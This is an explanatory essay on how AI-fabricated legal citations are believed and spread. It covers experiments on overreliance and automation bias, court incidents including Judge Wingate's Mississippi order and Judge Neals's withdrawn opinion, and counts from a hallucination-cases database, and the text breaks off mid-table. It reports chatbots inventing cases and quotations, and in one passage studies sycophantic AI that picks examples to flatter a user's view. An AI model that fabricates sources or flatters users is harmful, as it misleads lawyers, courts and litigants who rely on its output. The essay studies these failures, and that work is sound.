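Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. In *Lee v. R&R Home Care* (2025), a lawyer who had drafted a filing with Google's Gemini said he knew such tools could hallucinate, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Yet he had not verified the sources. Greaves likewise admitted that he "obviously did not read the cited cases carefully". Neither man could then plead ignorance, so their accounts are better evidence that lawyers skip checks they know they should make. But candour can also be a strategy. The lawyer in *Lee* asked for a lighter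 penalty than Hamilton's on the grounds that he had been open about using AI.

In their published explanations, professionals say almost nothing about the chance of being caught. A lawyer who skipped a check because the other side seemed unlikely to notice would be unlikely to tell the judge. The lawyer in Hawaii came closest to discussing it, telling a reporter by phone that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it's only a problem for those who get caught.

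## Why a wrong AI answer is believed

Some lawyers, including Steven Schwartz by his own account, don't check AI answers because it never occurs to them that the answers could be made up. Experiments on AI advice help to explain why. In the most useful ones, researchers secretly made the advice wrong and recorded who accepted it.

### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output or using AI where it does not deserve trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A lawyer who distrusts chatbots may still paste in a chatbot's citations because the brief is due at midnight.

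One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the bias leads people to act on wrong suggestions or to overlook problems because the machine didn't flag them. A lawyer might cite a fake case, for example, or miss an overruling because the software gave no warning.

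*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how 22 studies measured reliance on AI. The simplest measure, how often people accept wrong advice, can mislead because it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. Most of the studies therefore asked people to answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and recorded whether they switched. This lets researchers identify people who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

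In many studies, people also reported how confident they were. Confidence is a weak indicator of whether someone was right to rely on the AI, but it matters for whether they check the answer, since a person who feels sure has little reason to open the source.

Switching is a poor measure for legal research because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case usually has no case of her own to switch from. Acceptance and confidence are more relevant. The participants also represent lawyers poorly, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people.

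### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

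Most participants could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right. The table gives the share of correct answers in the first and third experiments, including questions on which people had the chatbot but didn't use it.

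| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

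The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers were wrong even without AI. The 14.3-point fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better guide. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If its advice affected only those questions, it lowered accuracy on them by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So for every 100 times people got a wrong answer from the chatbot, they repeated it about 80 times, but only about 27 of those answers would otherwise have been right.

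The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. On questions without AI, participants limited to 30 seconds per question got 32.6% right, against 46.9% for those with no limit. But the time limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3% against 74.6%). It seems to have reduced their ability to find the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and got the question right in only 6% of cases, compared with about 20% overall. If lawyers are similar, a deadline may not make them more likely to accept a wrong answer, but it leaves them less able to correct one.

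In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

Even with payment and feedback, participants who got wrong advice scored well below the 64.2% they managed without AI. The gap was no smaller than in the group without payment or feedback, though each person answered only one question without AI, so that baseline is rough. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The distinction matters for lawyers, who have plenty at stake but rarely get feedback on whether a citation was correct.

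Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they do when using a calculator. Across the three experiments, they classify as surrender 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer.

The definition of surrender is about how people think, but the measure records only their answers. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, got 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The experiments are good evidence that wrong answers from a chatbot make people less accurate and no less sure, but weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

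### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the AI model they used almost always got them wrong.

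In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, AI access cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI access raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

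Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the third study, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", with a reminder at every question. Answering therefore made money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. Under these rules, participants without AI said "I don't know" to 41% of the questions and got 27% right, losing about half a cent per question. Those with AI said "I don't know" to 8%, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question.

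The AI's advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When its answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Search engines now often show AI summaries automatically too.

In legal research, the equivalent of "I don't know" is telling a client or a partner that no case seems to support the point. Schwartz and Jae Lee, the lawyer in *Park v. Kim*, both turned to ChatGPT after other searches had failed. At that point they might have reported that there was nothing to cite, but ChatGPT gave each of them something. The experiments used film trivia, which is very different from a federal brief, but they suggest that people are much less likely to make this kind of admission when an answer is available.

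### Why the answers are convincing

People believe wrong AI answers partly because of how they are written. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models imitate experts, with citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing. The models present invented material in the same tone as facts, so readers can't use tone to tell them apart. Citations are especially persuasive because readers are used to taking them as a sign that somebody looked up the source.

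The wording of the request can also mislead, especially when the user asks for support for one side, as Schwartz did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a mathematical account of what happens when an AI picks its examples to suit the user's view. It applies even to a user who reasons perfectly. Suppose she believes a hypothesis $h^*$ and is comparing it with a rival $h$. By Bayes' rule, each new example $d$ multiplies the odds in favour of $h^*$ by

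$$\frac{p(d \mid h^*)}{p(d \mid h)}$$

If $h$ is true and the examples come from the real world, this ratio will be below 1 often enough to correct her. If the AI instead generates examples that fit $h^*$, the ratio will tend to be above 1 whatever the truth is, so she becomes surer without getting closer to the right answer. In an accompanying experiment, people who used a standard GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third, which is a small effect.

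An AI answer can mislead without any hallucination. A lawyer who asks for cases that support her argument might get five real ones, but she can't tell from their number how many cases go the other way.

Some people are easier to mislead than others. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were less likely to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also links a low need for cognition to being persuaded by an AI adviser. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

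### Doctors, radiologists and judges

Professionals know their subject and have more to lose than survey participants, so they might be harder to mislead. The best evidence on this comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

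Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

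*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, people also defer more to AI output that is harder to verify. If that is also true of lawyers, they will trust a tool more about what a judgment held than about whether the judgment exists, which is easier to check.

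Experience gives some protection against believing a wrong AI answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

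Wrong suggestions changed how the radiologists read the mammograms even though they had the images in front of them, so a bad summary can mislead someone who has the primary source open. Ten correct suggestions were enough to make the system credible, far fewer than a lawyer would see in a few months of trouble-free use. But the error rate of 12 in 40 was artificial, so the study can't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in a hospital.

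These trials leave open whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, and varied only whether they attributed the score to a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts corrected it less if they thought an AI had produced it, leaving their revised marks 22% further from the objective rating than if they thought a person had.

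The evidence on lawyers and judges is thinner. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that both groups are especially prone to overreliance on AI because they may see it as efficient and impartial. It supports this with court incidents, which show that some lawyers believed wrong answers but not that lawyers are more likely to do so than other people.

By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies, found no evidence that judges relied too much on risk-assessment tools, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The tools had modest effects at most, and in one study the influence of their recommendations shrank over time.

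That is a counterexample to the idea that everyone defers to machines, but it may not extend to chatbots. A judge who sees a risk score has also seen the defendant's file and many similar defendants, so she probably has her own view to weigh against the score. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case she has never heard of has no prior view to weigh against its answer.

### When it is rational to defer

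One could object that this behaviour is not a bias, because following a usually correct adviser is sensible. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Their data give the objection more support than one might expect. The chatbot in the first experiment was right about half the time. Averaging the two accuracy rates, 71.0% and 31.5%, gives about 51%, which is better than the 45.8% that people managed without it. So people did slightly better overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If *a* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, access to it improves accuracy when

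$$71.0a + 31.5(1-a) > 45.8$$

which is true when *a* is above about 36%. Most people's experience of chatbots is much better than that.

Doctors may even defer too little to AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use a language model scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so a physician who had copied its answers would have done better on those cases. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most.

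Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following their AI could not have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was almost always wrong. That argument doesn't quite work, since whether it is rational to follow advice depends on what people have reason to expect, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail. Newer models often got most of the same questions right.

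The effect of money is harder to explain away. The advice was the same for everyone, but people who could lose money asked for it less often and got more answers right. Some of the unpaid participants probably accepted advice they doubted, or could have doubted with a little thought.

So the objection succeeds when someone only needs the most likely answer, the system is more accurate than they are, and they have nothing better to consult. These conditions hold in a lot of everyday use and in some legal work, such as deciding which of twenty possible cases to open first.

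This argument fails for citations because the lawyer has something better to consult. Participants in these experiments mostly chose between the AI's answer and their own, but a lawyer who doubts ChatGPT's account of a judgment can open the judgment instead of relying on her memory. If nearly all of a tool's citations are real, the tool may well be more reliable than her memory, but it is still less reliable than the judgment itself. The time it takes to check may tempt her not to, but it gives her no extra reason to believe the answer.

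*Park v. Kim* requires lawyers to read what they cite, even if the tool they use is always right. If a lawyer has only trusted a chatbot, her signature gives the judge a false idea of how much she checked the citation.

Lawyers who sign under the present rule are bound by its duty, even if AI comes to read judgments more accurately than they do. That accuracy could become a good argument for a new rule, perhaps one that lets lawyers certify that a named tool has checked their citations.

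## How an unchecked citation travels from a draft to a court order

Under *Park v. Kim*, the lawyer who signs a filing must read the cases it cites. But several other people usually handle a false citation before a court relies on it, and any of them could open the source.

### Who relies on whom

A chatbot's citation often goes first to a paralegal, a new lawyer or a colleague doing the research, who may hand over a rough draft expecting the signing lawyer to review it. The signing lawyer assumes that whoever found the cases has read them, as LoDuca did with Schwartz. Some filings also pass through local counsel, a lawyer near the court who files papers for a lawyer from elsewhere and may treat the job as a formality.

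The opposing lawyers read the filing for weak arguments and may not expect a fellow lawyer to cite a case that doesn't exist. The judge's law clerk, often a recent graduate, then researches and drafts for the judge. If neither side has disputed a citation, the clerk can easily take their silence for agreement. The judge trusts the clerk's draft. Later lawyers trust the judge, and they have more reason to than anyone before them, because a judgment is a primary source they are supposed to rely on.

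Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave nobody checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people each independently catch a false citation half the time. The chance that it gets past all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each person relaxes because the other four are also looking, and catches it one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is worse than the 50% chance of it getting past one person who catches half.

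### Judge Wingate's order in Mississippi

House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to stop it. On July 20, 2025, U.S. District Judge Henry Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can consider a longer-lasting injunction.

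The order got basic facts about the case wrong. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors an appeals court later described. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, and listed two officials as defendants in roles they had not been sued in. It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that the law does not contain. It stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes. It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

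Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, according to Tallahatchie News' *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi’s anti-DEI law*. Two days after the order, the state's lawyers asked Wingate to correct it, and the plaintiffs did not object. On July 23 he replaced the order with a new version that carried the original date, and removed the first version from the docket, the court's public list of filings.

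The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision. *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) reported on July 28 that Mississippi Today reporters had searched for the case and could not find it. The state asked Wingate to explain the errors and to restore the original order to the docket beside the corrected one. He refused on August 1, blaming "clerical errors" and adding that "no further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*.

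Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether AI had played a part. Wingate (2025) replied in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. The clerk's early draft had then gone onto the docket without the usual reviews, which include a citation-checking tool. This was also a case of substituting AI output for primary sources, here the complaint and the statute rather than precedents. Anyone who had compared the order with the complaint would have seen that the order named the wrong plaintiffs.

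Wingate's account explains the first order better than the second. He blamed the errors on the release of an unreviewed draft, but *Cousins* was still in the version that replaced it. Either his staff did not give the corrected order the usual review, or the review failed to catch *Cousins*, which one search would have shown to be missing. His letter does not mention *Cousins*, though Vance and Bose had reported the problem twelve weeks earlier.

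He also defended the word "clerical", saying he meant that his chambers had failed to confirm some information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. In his favour, neither side had asked him to lift the order because of the errors. But a court grants a restraining order partly on evidence of imminent harm, such as sworn statements and cancelled programmes, so inventing that evidence is more serious than misspelling a name.

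Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. At the hearing, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the fabrications "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *5th Circuit weighs reassignment after judge used AI to draft ruling* (2026).

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered the chief district judge to reassign the case. Smith's opinion cited "extraordinarily grave errors". *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) quotes Smith's description of the orders as "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law,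 but the mention of AI was a jibe rather than a finding. Robinson notes that the opinion relies on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, which concerns the first restraining order and not the injunction.

The majority based its ruling on both the fabrications and its view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the decision doesn't show that invented facts alone would have led to his removal from the case. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and the state can enforce it again in the meantime. That leaves the plaintiffs worse off, although they did not write the order and supported correcting it.

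### Judge Neals's opinion in New Jersey

On the day Wingate replaced his order, U.S. District Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case. Shareholders were suing CorMedix, a drug company, for allegedly lying about one of its products. On June 30, 2025, Neals had refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to the judge on July 22 to point out errors in the opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. It also attributed two statements to CorMedix and its chief executive that the shareholders had never accused them of making. The opinion said that one of the three cases, *Dang v. Amarin*, applied a doctrine that lets courts assume a company knew about problems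 with its core products, but the judge in *Dang* had rejected that argument and dismissed the lawsuit.

Companies had won all three cases, but the opinion presented the cases as support for shareholders, so CorMedix's lawyers had an obvious reason to look them up.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned generative AI for legal research, but he had only told staff about the rule verbally. The intern's draft reached the docket without review.

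Neals's letter is dated October 20 and Wingate's October 21. Both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and the surrounding passages are nearly identical. The judges or their staff probably worked from shared wording. It would be a mistake to treat the letters as two independent descriptions of how a draft bypasses review, though the overlap doesn't make either account false. Both judges have since tightened their review rules.

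Neals issued a new opinion on August 19 and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The errors may not have affected the result, although a judge who has already ruled once may be inclined to rule the same way again. Grassley (2025) complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to footnote 13, which records that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention AI or false quotations, so a lawyer who had relied on the June opinion would learn that it had been withdrawn but not what was wrong with it.

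At least one group of lawyers had relied on Neals's opinion. They represented shareholders in a lawsuit against another drug company, and filed a notice telling the court about the opinion as a new decision in their favour. They agreed to withdraw the notice after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the opinion's errors.

This is harder to prevent than an ordinary fabricated citation. A lawyer who opened Neals's opinion in early July would have found a genuine decision by a federal judge that supported her argument, which is all that verification normally requires. To discover the problem, she would also have had to open the cases Neals cited.

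### Shahid v. Esaam in Georgia

The errors in the Mississippi and New Jersey cases began in the judges' offices, but those in the Georgia case seem to have come from a party's lawyer. Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after notifying her by publication, a printed notice used when someone cannot be found. She had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

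Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered by citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. Two of them then appeared in the trial court's order refusing Shahid's request. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the appeals court noted that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch (Watkins, 2025). The court made no finding about who put the two cases into the order and could only speculate that AI was involved.

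In *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the winning side also wrote the draft, and the risk was that its lawyers would slant real evidence. A judge who signs a draft like the one in *Shahid* also adopts its invented law, and the signature indicates to later readers that a court has considered that law.

Shahid's side spotted the two fake citations and raised them when asking for permission to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia granted permission on July 18, 2024 (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*). On June 30, 2025, more than eleven months after Shahid's side had pointed out the fakes, the court cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

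An ordinary rule of appeals could have kept the order in force for longer. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. This makes trusting the previous reader a legal rule as well as a habit. Watkins held that Shahid had overcome the presumption by showing that both cases in the order were fictitious. Showing that the trial court had misread a real case might not have been enough.

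### Opponents as a check

The table compares the four false texts. The times run from the date of the order, except in *Shahid*, where they run from the grant of permission to appeal.

| Text | Apparent source of the errors | Who noticed | When they noticed | When a court acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate's first order | Clerk using Perplexity | Lawyers on both sides | Within 2 days | 3 days |
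| *Cousins*, in both versions of Wingate's order | Not explained | Reporters | Within 8 days | 15 months, in the appeal ruling |
| Neals's opinion | Intern using ChatGPT | Lawyers for the losing side | Within 22 days | 23 days |
| *Shahid* trial order | Draft by the winner's lawyer | The losing side | Before permission to appeal | More than 11 months |

Opponents quickly noticed errors about things they knew first-hand. Mississippi's lawyers knew whom they were facing and what their own statute said, and CorMedix knew what it had told investors. An error is harder to notice when it involves an unfamiliar 1974 case like *Cousins*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists wrong parties, misquoted law, unsupported facts and unknown individuals as the errors that the state raised in its motion, but does not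 list *Cousins*.

When an error starts in chambers, the parties see it too late to prevent the ruling. Each side can inspect the other's brief before the judge decides, but neither sees the clerk's draft. The losing side can only object afterwards, to the judge who made the mistake or to a higher court. The winning side has little reason to look for flaws in an order in its favor, though the Mississippi plaintiffs did support a correction.

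The check can fail on both sides of a case at once. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute in another Mississippi federal court, the lawyers for Tom Withers and for the city all filed papers with hallucinated citations. The Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* states that the court raised the matter on its "own initiative". In December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock ordered all four lawyers to explain why she should not punish them.

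On each side, one lawyer drafted with AI and a local lawyer filed the result without reviewing it, according to Ground News' *Judge rules both sides in lawsuit misused AI, disqualifies lawyers*. Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* reports that Judge Aycock blamed the lawyers' "practice of blindly relying on technology". In June 2026 she removed all four from the case, so both clients had to find new lawyers.

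Although the court raised the problem itself, one or both sides may already have noticed the other's fakes. A lawyer whose own brief came from a chatbot would have a reason to keep quiet, because a complaint could lead the court to check both sides' citations. Either way, having lawyers on both sides gave the judge much less protection than the adversarial system is supposed to provide. If lawyers who use AI carelessly are also careless about checking the other side's papers, this will happen more often as AI use spreads.

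### Corrections that need correcting

A fake citation can go uncorrected even after someone points it out. In her appeal brief, Lynch did not withdraw the two fake citations in the *Shahid* order or respond to Shahid's argument about them. Of the brief's 15 citations, 11 were new and wrong. Seven were to cases that do not exist, and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point. Lynch cited one of the nonexistent cases, *Johnson v. Johnson*, to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal. Georgia's courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute Lynch cited does not allow such fees. The court fined Lynch $2,500.

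Answering a complaint with the same method that caused it is likely to produce new fakes. Wingate's corrected order had a different problem. It fixed many of the errors but left *Cousins* in place. This can easily happen when an opponent provides a list of mistakes, because it is easy to fix those and assume the list is complete. Suppose a document has ten errors and the opponent has an 80% chance of catching each one. On average the opponent will miss two, and the chance of catching all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. After finding one fabrication, the person making the correction should check the whole document against the sources.

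### How legal databases display fake cases

A judge who punishes a lawyer for inventing a case usually has to name it, and legal databases copy what judges write. In the June 2023 *Mata* decision, Judge Castel attached the text of the invented case *Varghese* to his opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Within a day, Westlaw and Lexis had both loaded the full text anyway, according to UNC Law Library. They also turned the citations inside it into links, which led to other fake cases.

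Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the document, which readers could not search or click through. They also added disclaimers.

Both databases now put a warning above decisions that mention hallucinated authorities, and they try not to link the fake citations. Sometimes a link gets through and takes the reader to the real case with the same volume and page number, which for *Varghese* would be *J.D. v. Azar*. A careless reader might take a working link as a sign that the citation is valid, though anyone who read the page would see a different case.

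On June 5, 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried a warning, so some decisions may have one in only one database, although the two collections also differ. According to Westlaw's notice, the suspect citations probably came from a party or its lawyer and "are not attributable to the Court". That is right for *Mata* but would be wrong for an order like Wingate's, in which the court itself relied on *Cousins*. Editors can add a warning only after somebody has found the fake citation, so a judgment that quotes an undetected one carries no warning.

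Wingate and Neals dealt with this by taking their flawed texts off the public docket. Both wrote that they did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite the texts. The aim was sensible, but removal doesn't recall copies already downloaded, and it makes the errors harder to investigate. The Fifth Circuit could read Wingate's first order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, for which Smith called the panel "grateful, and, indeed, lucky." It would have been better to leave the text in place with a clear notice on every page, which would have discouraged citation and let others examine the errors.

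### Documented and feared persistence

Fake authorities have persisted in a few documented ways. *Cousins* stayed in a federal order even after a correction and a newspaper report. A court relied on two invented cases to decide a Georgia woman's request, and its decision stood until she won an appeal. Lawyers in another lawsuit cited Neals's opinion before they learned of its errors. Two major databases linked *Varghese* for a few days.

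The greater fear is that a fake case will become accepted law because one court quotes it and others follow. Something similar happened with the *Santa Clara* headnote, but there is no comparable example in these AI cases. UNC Law Library found that courts had cited *Mata* at least 265 times by June 2026, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, which used it as a warning.

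That is reassuring about *Varghese*, but it is the most famous fake case in American law, so it is the one judges are least likely to cite by mistake. An obscure fake case cited in an order that nobody appeals would be a better test, but much harder to find.

Smith's worry that the fabrications had affected Wingate's reasoning also remains unproven. Castel feared that a litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine. Watkins repeats this fear, but it too remains unproven. The losing sides in Mississippi, New Jersey and Georgia asked for corrections or appealed.

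No national figures exist on how often fake citations reach court orders. Robert Conrad, director of the federal courts' administrative office, told Grassley that his office does not systematically track even the incidents in which judges act over suspected AI use in court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises anyone who loses a case to check the decision for hallucinations, because that costs less than an appeal. This is good advice for a company like CorMedix, but a losing party without a lawyer or access to a legal database is much less likely to find the fake.

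## How many cases courts have found and who filed them

There are no official figures on fake citations. The fullest public record is the AI Hallucination Cases database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris. Demir reports that it listed 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, including 1,264 (57%) from that year. By November 23 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

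### How cases get into the database

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, after noticing while teaching that there was little data on hallucinations in law. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and discussed it more than in passing. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he calls a judgment call. He leaves out fake citations that have no link to AI.

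He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. For each case he records the court, the date, who used the AI, the tool, the kind of error, and the outcome, including any fine.

Many entries rely on inference. In late May 2026, Charlotin had marked AI use as "implied" in 39 of the 50 most recent decisions, and only six entries named a tool. Inferring AI use from a citation to a nonexistent case is usually reasonable, but people also made citation errors before chatbots, so a few entries may be ordinary human mistakes.

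Coverage also depends on who sends in cases. Charlotin credited outside contributors for 22 of those 50 decisions. All six Canadian decisions came from a single contributor, as did three of the four from Florida's appeals courts. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because nobody there is submitting cases.

### Growth since 2023

The list includes *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, which a court decided on June 14, 2023, eight days before *Mata*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had cited several fake cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) pointed out this earlier case in June 2025, when the database held 149 cases. A mailing-list message, *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025), recorded the July total. The last column of the table gives the average number of cases added per day since the previous count.

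| Date | Cases listed | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 8, 2025 | 149 | – |
| July 16, 2025 | 212 | 1.7 |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 3.0 |
| About May 29, 2026 | 1,522 | 5.4 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.7 |

Bloomberg Law reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions listed in December 2025 were from that year, which leaves about 70 from 2023 and 2024 together.

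In 2026 the growth seems to have stopped. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by November 23. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models.

Part of the decline is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025, but by October 2026 it held 939 from before 2026, so Charlotin and his contributors found nearly a quarter of those cases after 2025 ended. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 86 more cases to match the first, and late discoveries could easily supply them. They less easily explain the fourth quarter, which is on pace for about 200 cases and would have to more than double. Some of the decline is probably real, at least in the number of decisions.

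### The lawyers who were caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to find out which American lawyers were getting into trouble. She read the court orders in 114 cases, from June 2023 to early October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing had errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. She then looked up the size of each firm, 129 in total because some cases involved more than one.

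| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
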